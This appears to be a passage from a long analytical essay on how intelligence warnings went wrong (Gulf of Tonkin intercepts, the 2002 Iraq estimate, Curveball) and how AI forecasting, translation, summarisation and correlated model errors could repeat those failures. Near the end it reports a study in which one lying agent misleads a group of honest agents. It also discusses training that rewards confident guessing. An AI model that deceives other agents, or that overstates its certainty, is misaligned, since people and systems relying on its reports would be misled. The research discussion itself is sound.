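Historians still disagree about the review. American intelligence estimates in 1984 judged that Soviet leaders did not expect an imminent war and that much of the alarm was propaganda. The historian Simon Miles has argued more recently that RYAN was far from fully working in 1983 and that the danger that autumn was exaggerated. Copies of the instructions to the stations survive, but an order to report lit windows is not enough to establish what Soviet leaders believed, which remains much less certain.

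### What AI forecasts have achieved

RYAN tried to predict a decision by foreign leaders, a task that is still difficult for AI. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a study for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, found no system that could reliably and consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints. The researchers reviewed three years of literature, examined commercial tools and interviewed government users, academics and companies.

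They gave two main reasons. The first is that wars and coups are rare, and records of them are patchy and inconsistent. Weather forecasters also predict rare events, but they have abundant data on the ordinary storms from which cyclones develop. The second is that a single person's decision can start a conflict, and that person may be impulsive, opportunistic or lying. Better models may get more out of poor data, but they cannot add to the small number of past surprise attacks available to study.

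The study distinguishes three kinds of forecast. Scores for a country's general instability may cover years, forecasts of uncertain outcomes such as an election cover weeks or months, and predictions of where an event will happen usually cover a week or less. The researchers saw more promise in tracking indicators and working out possible consequences after a shock than in predicting the day a war will begin. They also recommended that analysts treat a model's output as one data point, not as finished intelligence.

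The study mentions two apparent successes: a company's reportedly accurate prediction of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and Raven Sentry, an American military tool that predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. These are encouraging, but their value is hard to judge without knowing how many false predictions accompanied them, because a program that predicted an invasion every month would also have predicted the one in February 2022.

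The more recent *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested five language models on a war that began after their training data ended, so they could not have memorised the outcome. The researchers picked 11 moments in the Middle East conflict between 27 February and 6 March 2026 and gave the models only the news published up to each one. They asked 42 questions in all, such as whether Iran would retaliate or the United Kingdom would join in.

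The researchers scored each model's probability forecasts by how close they came to the outcome, so an 80% forecast received 0.8 if the event happened and 0.2 if it did not. Answering "50%" to every question would have received 0.5. The models averaged 0.72 overall. They averaged 0.79 on questions about energy and markets, but 0.67 on both those about escalation thresholds and those about political signals. When nine countries had become involved and Israel had begun a ground invasion of Lebanon, the average fell to 0.55.

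These scores should be read with caution because the measure rewards overconfidence. A forecaster who gives 70% to events that happen 70% of the time scores 0.58, but would score 0.70 by calling them all certain. Li and colleagues noticed that assertive models could benefit from this, and they treat the scores as secondary to what the models wrote.

The answers from 27 February, the day before the first strikes, are probably the most relevant to warning. All five models identified that American strikes might be imminent. But when asked separately whether Washington might prefer sanctions or diplomacy, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave considerable weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks and treated the military build-up as mainly a way to gain leverage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated diplomacy much lower, and its answers to the two questions were more consistent. An analyst using the same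 model and the same news could therefore have got a more alarming or less alarming answer depending on the question.

The test provides little evidence about false alarms, because the researchers chose moments from a war that actually happened. Most crises that a warning system monitors end without war. To estimate a false-positive rate, researchers would have to ask the models similar questions during many crises that ended peacefully. All five models are also older than the best ones now available, so their scores are a poor guide to current ability.

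### Chinese firms that track American forces

Private companies now sell a form of warning that states once needed their own satellites and listening posts to get. MizarVision, founded in Hangzhou in 2021, uses AI to catalogue American forces from satellite images and ship and aircraft signals. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that images attributed to the firm showed the numbers and types of aircraft gathering at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar just before the war with Iran.

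Anomaly detection is most useful in cases like this one, where the aircraft were really there and preparing to attack. But analysts cannot tell from a count of aircraft whether they will attack, or whom. The same concentration could have been meant as "leverage", which was the interpretation in two of the models' outputs.

The firms' claims about warning deserve more doubt than their pictures. MizarVision says it followed the American build-up before the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, "months in advance". Yet analysts told the newspaper that the operation had surprised Beijing. The firm may have seen the ships when nobody could tell what they were for, or it may have recognised the pattern only afterwards. Another Hangzhou company, Jing'an Technology, published what it said was a recording of two American stealth bombers talking to each other, then deleted it.

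Companies have a commercial incentive to publicise their successes and not their false alarms. Jing'an says it logged more than 100,000 military movements within days. If software wrongly marked 0.1% of them as preparations for an attack, its customers would have to sort out about 100 false warnings. Some of those customers may be in countries that have no second source to check the warnings against.

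### Can more sensors reduce false alarms?

The best argument for using AI in warning systems is that it can do a second check that people don't have time for. If a thousand alerts arrive in a day and each takes a person five minutes to compare with other evidence, the work takes more than 80 hours. Software can compare them all with radar, satellite images and radio signals almost at once, and send people only the alerts that pass this check.

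*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, describes American work on using AI to combine sensors in this way, so that missile warning can better separate real threats from space debris or reflected sunlight. Nearly the same two things caused one of the four senior American conferences and Petrov's alarm. American satellites have recognized missile plumes automatically since the 1970s, and the idea extends that practice.

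Hays also warns that AI could spread false positives between allied systems, or become unreliable if the allies' data disagree or an adversary has tampered with them. Combining sensors removes false alerts when their errors are independent, but when the errors share a cause, such as a faulty map or the same training data, the combined alert can look much better supported than it is.

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 suggest that a system combining sensors should not replace direct access to sensor data. NORAD's display combined data from satellites and radars, and it was wrong even though the sensors were working correctly. Officers discovered this because SAC and the Pentagon still received some sensor data directly. A modern system that merges every feed into a single threat score might have prevented Petrov's alarm, but if it replaced those direct feeds, a fault in the merging software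 would be much harder to notice. Keeping them requires money and screen space, and on most days they would only repeat what the combined display already showed.

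## Machine translation and summaries

After a detector or an analyst picks out an intercepted message, someone has to translate and summarise it for the commander. A poor choice of words at either step can make a routine message look like evidence of an attack. The best documented example is from the Gulf of Tonkin, off North Vietnam, on 4 August 1964. People did all the translating and summarising that day, but a language model can make nearly all the same mistakes.

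### The battle of 4 August 1964

On 2 August, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox*, which was collecting signals intelligence along the coast. That attack was real, and American listening posts had intercepted the preparations in time to warn the ship. Two days later the *Maddox* was back with a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, and the two ships spent part of the night firing at boats that were not there. President Lyndon Johnson ordered retaliatory air strikes, and within days Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which let him use force in Southeast Asia as he saw fit.

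Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), reconstructed the intercepts in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, a study the agency kept classified until 2005. He used 122 signals intelligence reports and translations, whereas the official version had used 15. He found that the North Vietnamese navy had attacked nobody that night and was mainly concerned with salvaging two torpedo boats damaged on 2 August.

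At about 6:15 p.m. local time, a Marine listening post at Phu Bai, in South Vietnam, sent an alert of the highest priority about a possible naval operation against the destroyers that night. A second report, 25 minutes later, named three boats that had orders to "make ready for military operations". The intercept behind both reports mentioned no target or enemy, and it was only the opening of a longer message that nobody had fully intercepted. The Vietnamese phrase for military operations, *hanh quan*, can also mean a long march or movement, which for a boat would be a voyage. A tug was about to tow one of the three boats on such a voyage.

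A Navy listening post at San Miguel, in the Philippines, translated the same intercept as a message about refuelling and titled its report "Replenishment of DRV Naval Vessel" (DRV was the Democratic Republic of Vietnam, or North Vietnam). Refuelling is not urgent, so San Miguel gave its report a much lower priority than the alarming translation had. The alarming translation therefore arrived first, and San Miguel's report went out about two hours after the destroyers had stopped firing.

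The warning also became more definite as it was passed on. The Marines at Phu Bai had written "possible" and "possibly", but Captain John Herrick, who commanded the two destroyers, told his superiors that he had information indicating an imminent attack by torpedo boats. He did not know that the Marines had guessed the target. NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), a reply to Hanyok by the agency's policy director, Louis Giles, defends the guess as prudent so soon after a real attack. That is fair, but the Marines could have given the same warning and added that the intercept did not mention the destroyers.

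Phu Bai sent what amounted to a correction at almost the same moment the destroyers opened fire. It reported that two damaged torpedo boats were being taken under tow. One was T-333, which the analysts had earlier reported as preparing for operations, and they added that it would apparently not take part in any. NSA did not then caution everyone who had received the first alert, though Hanyok argues that it should have.

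Radar contacts appeared for a few sweeps and vanished. Sonar crews kept hearing what they took for torpedoes, until officers realised the noise came from their own ships' violent turns. Pilots overhead saw the destroyers' wakes but no others. Within an hour of the last shots, Herrick reported that the action left "many doubts", except for an apparent ambush at the start, and suggested searching for wreckage in the morning.

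### Two messages become one

At 2:33 p.m. in Washington, while Herrick's doubts were circulating, NSA issued a translation in which a North Vietnamese naval authority reported shooting down two planes in the battle area and having "sacrificed two ships". Officials took this as the enemy's own account of the night's fighting, and it seemed to resolve those doubts.

San Miguel had intercepted two messages a few minutes apart. In one, the sender claimed to have fired at two aircraft, damaging at least one, and added, "We sacrificed two comrades". Hanyok thinks this referred to the fight on 2 August. In the other, observers reported seeing enemy aircraft fall into the sea and thought an enemy vessel might have been damaged. They had probably seen American flares and gun flashes from far away. NSA apparently joined the two messages, so casualties from the earlier fight and the new sightings appeared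 to belong to one battle. The second message had its own serial number, but San Miguel did not send the translation showing it until 8 August.

No one yet knows how "comrades" became "ships", because the Vietnamese text is missing. The historian Edwin Moise has pointed out that a Vietnamese phrase for losing two comrades could hardly mean losing two ships.

The timing should also have made analysts suspicious. The North Vietnamese had the message ready to transmit about an hour after the destroyers opened fire, and they first had to write and encrypt it by hand. The shooting continued for almost another hour. NSA's translation did not highlight the timing, and officials received it after the battle, so they assumed the North Vietnamese had written the message after the battle too.

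Perhaps fewer than ten people staffed NSA's crisis centre. They were tired from shifts of 12 to 16 hours, and some of the linguists had left language school only a year or two before. Ray Cline, a former CIA deputy director, recalled that officials wanted the intercepts quickly and "didn't want anybody to take any time to analyze it". One linguist remembered that the analysts could not tell whether the message was about that night. In what Hanyok calls a mental "coin toss", they decided that it was, because the time of the intercept overlapped with the fighting, but none of this uncertainty appeared in the translation.

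Some of the doubt reached Johnson, who wrote in his memoirs that experts had told him the phrase could mean two boats or two men. Giles treats this as proof that NSA shared its uncertainty about even a single word. Yet when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed five reasons that afternoon for believing the attack had happened, two came from the translation, including that the enemy had announced the loss of two boats.

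### Fifty-nine reports, six of them used

NSA's later summaries made the attack look even more certain. One included the sentence "Khoai had met the enemy". Khoai was probably the commander of the torpedo boat squadron. The sentence puzzled researchers for years because nobody could find the original, but Hanyok traced it to an intercept that San Miguel had translated as "When you meet the enemy T333 must mobilize". The summary had turned an instruction for a possible future clash into a report of a past one, mostly by changing the tense. Another summary mentioned two bombers that had apparently shadowed the destroyers. In the underlying intercept, a North Vietnamese merchant ship had reported two single-propeller planes, which were probably American.

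The choice of which reports to include did more damage than any one rewording. Hanyok identified 59 reports and translations relevant to the supposed attack. NSA's official chronology, finished in October 1964, contained only the six that could suggest aggressive intentions. It left out the salvage work and the orders to avoid the Americans. The agency's summaries also didn't mention how little the Americans had intercepted, which is easy to leave out because there is no document to summarise. On 2 August, they had intercepted a stream of orders and position reports between the boats and the shore. On 4 August, they intercepted no orders for an attack and no radar signals from attacking boats.

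Hanyok found no sign of fabricated evidence or of orders from above. He thinks the staff believed in the attack and explained away whatever contradicted it, although he calls the summaries "deliberately skewed". Giles accepts that there was no attack but rejects that charge. He replies that NSA sent its reports to the CIA, the Joint Chiefs and others, that the chronology was an internal history, and that an early NSA summary acknowledged that the boats named in the first alert had not taken part. The summary did say this, but it also suggested that boats from another base had attacked instead. Hanyok calculates that those boats would have had to travel at nearly 70 miles an hour.

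The two men also disagree about the word "actual". An NSA summary of 6 August referred to "the actual attack" on 2 August, and Giles reads the word as a discreet sign of doubt about the reported attack on 4 August. Hanyok answers in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006) that the full sentence merely contrasts the attack with the threats that preceded it, and that the summary also used "actual" for North Vietnamese involvement on 4 August. Hanyok's reading is more convincing. Even if Giles were right, the doubt was too faint to help a president who had an afternoon to decide, since two specialists could still disagree four decades later about whether it was there.

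### Would Johnson have struck anyway?

Perhaps none of this mattered, because the administration already wanted a larger war. NSA's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* says that officials had a draft of the resolution ready by June 1964 and that the Pentagon had picked out 94 targets in North Vietnam. It concludes, "Had the 4 August incident not occurred, something else would have". McNamara told the Senate in 1968 that he would have gone ahead without the intercepts, which were "not the deciding factor".

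The timing partly supports him. Johnson had approved the strike by about 2 p.m., half an hour before NSA issued the merged translation. But Phu Bai's alert had reached Washington that morning, before any news of shooting, and had prepared everyone to believe that news. Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the commander in the Pacific, then recommended a delay until better information arrived. According to the NSA history, the merged translation arrived and convinced both Sharp and Johnson, and the bombers took off. The translation probably removed the best chance of reversing a decision Johnson had already made.

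Johnson also held back on other occasions, which an eagerness to strike does not explain. He did not retaliate for the real attack on 2 August. On 18 September, two other destroyers in the gulf fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts and claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. The Joint Chiefs ordered a search, which found no debris, and the available intercepts showed the North Vietnamese on the defensive. Johnson ordered no strike. He already had the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution by then, so the comparison with 4 August is imperfect, but it suggests that the evidence made some difference.

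### The missing caveats of 2002

Senior NSA officials tried to block the release of Hanyok's study. According to the National Security Archive, the New York Times reported that they feared comparisons with the flawed intelligence used to justify the Iraq war. The comparison is apt with regard to caveats. On 1 October 2002, American agencies completed a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Three days later they published an unclassified paper with key judgments drawn from it. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two texts in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004).

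Many of the changes were tiny. The public paper dropped "We judge that" from the classified sentence "We judge that Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW [biological weapons] agents". The official in charge told the committee's staff that he had asked the drafters to avoid "we" for purely stylistic reasons, since nobody knew yet whose name would be on the paper. He also thought the heading "key judgments" made it obvious that these were judgments.

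That explanation is both believable and worrying, because a style rule can make a claim sound more certain without anyone intending it. The rule may also explain the worst omission. The classified text said "we have little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile before estimating it at 100 to 500 tons. The public paper left out that caveat and gave "a few hundred metric tons". The agencies could have kept the caveat and followed the rule by writing "There is little specific information". They had done this before, in a 1998 public paper on Iraq that used "we" only once but kept phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests".

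In one sentence, the public paper kept a hedge but moved it to a different claim. The classified estimate read "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four named chemical agents. The public paper stated the renewed production as fact and applied "probably" to the list of agents. An editor or a program that only counted hedging words would have found one in each version and missed the change.

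The public paper also omitted or obscured dissents. Air Force intelligence, which had the main responsibility for analysing drones, did not believe that Iraq's were primarily meant to deliver chemical or biological weapons, but the paper left out its footnote. The Energy Department, whose specialists knew most about nuclear technology, thought that Iraq's aluminium tubes were probably not for enriching uranium. The paper attributed this view to an unnamed "some" and the opposing view to "most intelligence specialists", although the agencies that analysed evidence from every kind of source were split two against two. Officials said that they avoided naming the dissenters because doing so could give Iraq a cover story. That is a legitimate worry, but the paper still gave readers the wrong idea of how divided the experts were.

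The public paper also said that Iraq could deliver biological agents "potentially against the U.S. Homeland", a phrase absent from the matching judgment in the classified text. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, a committee aide said that neither the CIA's director nor the official who had overseen the estimate could explain who had inserted it. Random errors would have gone both ways, but Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, observed that the changes "broke all in one direction", towards greater danger.

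The estimate would still have been wrong with every caveat restored. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports the committee's finding that the major classified judgments were themselves overstated or unsupported, and some rested on a discredited informant known as Curveball. But without the caveats, readers of the public paper had less reason to question those judgments.

### How a language model writes a summary

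A language model writes a summary one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, based on the instructions, the document and the text written so far. The software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This process does not compare the finished sentence with the document, although developers can add a separate check. When a file is too long to handle at once, software often cuts it into pieces, summarises each one and then summarises the summaries.

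Machine translation and summarization can go wrong in most of the ways that the intelligence work of 1964 and 2002 did. A model may merge two messages about aircraft, sent four minutes apart, into one event, or attach the date of one to the losses in the other. It may turn a statement about three boats into one about "the navy". A model asked for a single paragraph can easily leave out a dissenting footnote, and it may have no information showing that the dissenting agency is the one with the drone experts. It can also invent a connecting detail that makes the paragraph read more smoothly.

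Translation can introduce errors because a translator who has to produce one English sentence must choose one meaning for an ambiguous word. *Hanh quan* could mean an operation or a voyage, and the usual military sense was wrong in this case. A program could also mistranslate names. The squadron commander's name, *Khoai*, is also an ordinary Vietnamese word for a tuber such as a potato, so a program that did not recognise it as a name might translate it as "potato". That error would be harmless because any reader would notice it, but nothing in a fluent sentence about military operations would alert the reader to a mistake.

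A model used differently might have helped in 1964. The best warning of an error was the disagreement between Phu Bai and San Miguel, which surfaced hours too late. Software could have produced several translations within seconds and flagged that they differed. It could also have read all 59 reports and listed those that contradicted the first alert. But someone would have had to ask for contradictions, because a model told to summarise the evidence for an attack would probably have produced something close to NSA's chronology.

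### Why training can reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains invented details more exactly than the usual account, which is that models predict words with no check on whether they are true. The paper treats word-by-word generation as a minor factor, since people also speak one word at a time.

Their argument begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Imagine a test that consists half of true statements and half of plausible false ones. A model can serve as a judge in this test if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model which judges badly must also write badly:

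rate of errors written ≥ 2 × (rate of errors in judging) − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *V*/*E* is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors. It is often small. For example, a question about someone's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. *δ* measures how poorly the model's probabilities match real frequencies, and it is usually small after pretraining. So if a model cannot distinguish true birthdays from false ones, it will produce false ones, even if its training text contained no errors.

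A model can learn facts that follow no pattern only if they appear often enough in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) presented an earlier version of this result. Intercepts are full of facts that follow no pattern, such as a captain's nickname, this month's call signs, or one port's slang for a missile.

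Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce these errors, but most tests reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. If a wrong answer instead lost three points, a guess with probability *p* of being right would score *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to stop penalising admissions of uncertainty, because they doubt that a few extra tests for hallucination will outweigh all the others.

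"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a simple test in which DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024, was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The theory fits transcription errors better than it fits hedges lost in summaries. A transcription program processing static is like the student in an exam, because "[inaudible]" never matches the word that was spoken and "load" sometimes does. But when a model summarises a clear document, the facts are in its input, so leaving out a "possibly" is hardly a guess. Kalai and colleagues do cover errors that contradict the prompt, such as miscounting the letters in a word the user typed, but I would be stretching their proof to explain lost hedges with it. The request for brevity is a more likely cause, and it had much the same effect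 on the people who wrote McNamara's list.

### Measured error rates

Two studies from 2025 give some idea of how often models overstate or misreport what they summarise. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries with the original scientific texts. The summaries came from ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B. A summary counted as overgeneralised if it made a broader claim than the original, for example by turning "the treatment worked in these patients" into "the treatment works". This example involves a change of tense, like the one that put Khoai in a battle.

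DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of summaries, even when instructed to be accurate. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters, working in 14 languages, judged about 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Serious sourcing problems appeared in 31%, and major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20%. The results were somewhat better than in a BBC test earlier that year. The assistants had to find their own sources, so the figures include bad searching as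 well as bad summarising.

The two studies disagree about whether newer models improve, and all the models tested are now more than a year old, so neither study provides a current error rate. Neither measured the translation of intercepts. Unlike a scientific abstract, a radio call through static is not clean, complete text written for readers to understand, so it is risky to assume that good scores on published documents will carry over to intercepts.

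### Three hedges, two summaries

Even a low error rate matters when reports pass through several summaries. Suppose a listening post intercepts a call from a coastguard officer on a small island. The table shows the call and two successive summaries, all invented.

| Version | Text | Doubt removed at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | "The baker says there are rocket launchers by the lighthouse. He may have meant the crane trucks. I haven't been up to look." | None |
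| First summary | "A coastguard officer passed on a local report of rocket launchers by the lighthouse, which he had not checked." | The launchers may be crane trucks |
| Second summary | "The coastguard reports rocket launchers by the lighthouse." | The sighting was second-hand, and the officer had not checked it |

The first summary keeps two of the three hedges but omits the only innocent explanation, that the vehicles were crane trucks. It looks careful enough that a reviewer might well approve it, yet nobody working from it alone could recover that explanation. The second summary also omits the baker, so his remark reads as the coastguard's own report. Its wording can still be defended, since the coastguard officer did, in a sense, report launchers.

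If each summary has a 10% chance of dropping any given hedge, and the losses are independent, a hedge has an 81% chance of surviving two summaries. The chance that all three hedges survive is 53% after two summaries and 28% after four. The writer of a later summary can't restore a lost hedge without going back to the intercept, which is quick only if each claim links to the original words.

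## Reports that seem to confirm each other

Suppose the baker who may have seen rocket launchers by the lighthouse tells two other customers, a fisherman and a teenager. The fisherman repeats it to a foreign diplomat, and the teenager posts it online. By evening a naval headquarters has an intercepted coastguard call, a diplomat's cable and a social media post, all describing rocket launchers by the lighthouse. An officer who doubted the call might find the three reports together convincing, although they all come from one man's glance at what may have been crane trucks.

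This is *circular reporting*, in which readers receive one source's claim by several routes and think several sources made it. It is an old problem in intelligence work, and AI adds new routes.

### How much agreement is worth

A matching report is strong evidence only if it is independent of the first, meaning that if there are no launchers, one false report does not make another more likely.

Bayes's rule shows how much this matters. It starts with the prior odds, which are the odds of the event before any report arrives. Each report then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, the number of times likelier the report is if the event is real than if it isn't. For three independent reports:

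odds afterwards = prior odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

Suppose the prior odds that launchers are on the island are 1 to 1,000, and each of the three reports is 20 times as likely to arrive if they are there. If the reports are independent, the odds become 8,000 to 1,000, a probability of about 89%. But the officer would have the same three reports if all of them repeated the baker. In that case, the second and third would have arrived whether or not he was right, so they don't change the odds, which stay at 20 to 1,000 after the first report, a probability of about 2%.

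Many real cases fall in between. Suppose each reporter sends a report 80% of the time when launchers are there and 4% of the time when they aren't, which gives the same ratio of 20. If the crane trucks look misleading to everyone, one false report might raise the chance of each of the others from 4% to 50%. Three matching reports would then give a probability of only about 5% that launchers are there. The reporters haven't copied each other, but their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

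An analyst can also discount similar reports too much. Real launchers would produce many of them, and an analyst who assumed they all came from one baker would miss the threat.

### Curveball

The October 2002 estimate on Iraq expressed "high confidence" that the country had biological weapons. The agencies relied largely on reports of mobile production facilities, and almost all of those reports came from Curveball, an Iraqi engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. The Robb-Silberman commission (2005), which President George W. Bush set up to investigate the intelligence failure, traced how this happened.

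German intelligence questioned Curveball and passed the results to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA circulated almost 100 reports from him. The Germans did not let American officers question him. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) notes that Curveball spoke in English and Arabic, and that his words were translated into German and then back into English.

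The DIA's human intelligence service considered itself a "conduit" and did not try to vet him, because it thought judging a source's credibility was the analysts' job. Analysts could check whether his story was consistent and technically plausible, but not whether he had seen what he described.

The October estimate attributed the mobile facilities to multiple sources without telling readers that about 100 of some 103 reports came from one man. The rest came from three other informants, who had each provided one report, so this was not purely circular reporting. The DIA had declared one of the three a fabricator in May 2002, but it never recalled his report or attached the warning to it electronically, so analysts had to remember that the warning existed. By July they were using the report again. Another informant took back his claims in 2003.

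US intelligence agencies grew more certain as Curveball's reports accumulated. In December 2000, an intelligence paper cited "credible reporting from a single source" and cautioned that the agencies could not confirm that Iraq was producing biological agents. In September 2002, the CIA's director, George Tenet, told senators "we know" that Iraq had developed mobile production of these agents. Nearly all the reporting on the subject between those dates came from Curveball, who had not been vetted, so his later reports added little to his first.

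There were plenty of warnings. An American official who met him in 2000 thought he had a hangover and noticed that he spoke excellent English, though the Germans had said he spoke none. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that the mobile units supposedly used, but analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put it up temporarily to deceive them. In April 2002 a second foreign service wrote that parts of his behaviour were typical of fabricators, but also that it was inclined to believe much of what he reported, which made the warning easier to dismiss than it looks in hindsight.

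At a heated CIA meeting in December 2002, an operations manager argued that the supposed corroboration of Curveball's claims showed only that he had been to certain places, and that he might have got some details from public material. An analyst replied that his reporting was detailed, technically accurate and confirmed by another source. The manager's argument was stronger, because a liar can also get public details right. A memo written after the meeting played down her doubts and mentioned that several foreign services had judged Curveball credible. Those services were assessing the same man's claims, so their agreement was not independent evidence that the facilities existed.

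The appearance of many sources also made warnings easier to dismiss. The CIA division chief who dealt with the Germans recalled that one of their representatives had told him Curveball might be a fabricator. He had thought this "no big deal" because he assumed that other reporting supported the claim. He said that he later warned Tenet and Tenet's deputy, John McLaughlin, but both denied being warned. Prados records that in February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations that other sources had corroborated Curveball's account.

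After the invasion, Curveball helped to confirm his own story. American forces found two trailers, and after he recognised parts of them in photographs, the CIA presented the trailers as evidence of a weapons programme. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), two CIA analysts lost their positions after questioning his reliability. The CIA recalled his reports in 2004, after travel records showed that he was outside Iraq when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident there.

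The commission partly blamed Curveball and the managers, but it thought the main cause was the agencies' strong assumption that Iraq was hiding weapons, which made one man's word seem sufficient.

### When several models make the same mistake

If three allied headquarters each show the same AI model a photograph of the lighthouse, and all three get the answer "rocket launchers", the second and third answers add very little evidence. Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect.

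*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. A model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, even when they had different makers and designs.

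Taking a majority vote among models doesn't necessarily solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it.

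These tests may exaggerate the problem, because a multiple-choice question can contain a trap that would also catch people answering independently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, adjusted for this by using other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They still found that pairs among their 38 models failed together more than chance would predict. They also measured how differently two models write by compressing their texts together, since similar texts compress better as a pair. The excess of shared errors in the most dissimilar pairs was about half that in the most similar pairs.

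Multiple-choice tests also make it hard to tell invented details from misread evidence. A model that invents a detail may invent a different one next time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday, so asking again or asking another model can expose the invention. A misreading is more likely to recur when the evidence itself is misleading. For example, three models might all mistake vacuum pumps on a manifest for nuclear equipment. A model's confidence isn't a reliable sign that it is right, either. In a small exploratory sample, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found wrong answers that models from two companies shared and that each model gave consistently.

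### When AI systems read each other's work

Many chatbots answer a question by searching a collection of documents and passing the best matches to a model. Other models now write some of those documents. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) ran an AI-text detector on the pages that ChatGPT cited for their test questions. The detector classed 39% of the pages as wholly or partly AI-written in January 2026 and 43% in June. Such detectors make mistakes. Also, most of the questions compared things like products or restaurants, so the share may be lower for other subjects.

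Druck and Smith then had models expand their own answers into articles, added these to the sources, and asked the questions again. In about 80% of 1,528 simulations, the models ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. In one set of questions, all ten answers named identical items in 3% of cases at the start and in 23% after one model-written article replaced an original source. The models also cited their own articles more often than expected by chance. The researchers work at a search-marketing firm. They left out questions with one correct answer, so the experiment shows that answers became more uniform but doesn't show that they became false.

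The loss of independent sources can be hard to notice. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, added AI-written articles to real search results for 1,000 questions, each made by combining some of the original pages. When these articles made up 67% of the documents, they filled about 80% of the top ten results. Answers to the questions stayed about as accurate, at 68% to 70%. Ten agreeing articles might therefore have been rewrites of the same few pages, and someone who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed. Developers can probably reduce search programs' preference for AI-written text, since *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) traced it to training data rather than to anything inherent in the programs.

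Agents, which are models that carry out tasks and exchange messages, can pass errors to one another. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave groups of five agents 120 short stories about objects being moved, such as a turnip that moves between a box, a bottle and a pantry. No agent saw every move, but by pooling what they had seen, they could work out where the object ended up. When all five were honest, most of the group found the right place in 72.5% of runs. When one agent that had seen the last move lied about it, the share fell to 14.2%. In about half of the failures, the group agreed on the wrong place, and in the rest it reached no agreement.

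An honest agent had also seen the last move and reported it. The others mentioned both accounts about equally often, but by the end about 71% of their statements accepted the liar's account and 25% accepted the honest agent's. In a separate test with one model, GPT-5.5, the liar made one false statement and left. The honest agents kept repeating it, and the group reached the truth far less often than when that agent had told them nothing. The most damaging lies described a later move that never happened, probably because a later move does not contradict an honest witness who saw an earlier one.

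The agents in this experiment used little or no step-by-step reasoning, and their task involved turnips rather than missiles. AI agents that help intelligence analysts may do better, particularly if they use newer models. But the effect does not require an agent that keeps lying, so one agent's honest mistake could plausibly spread in a similar way.

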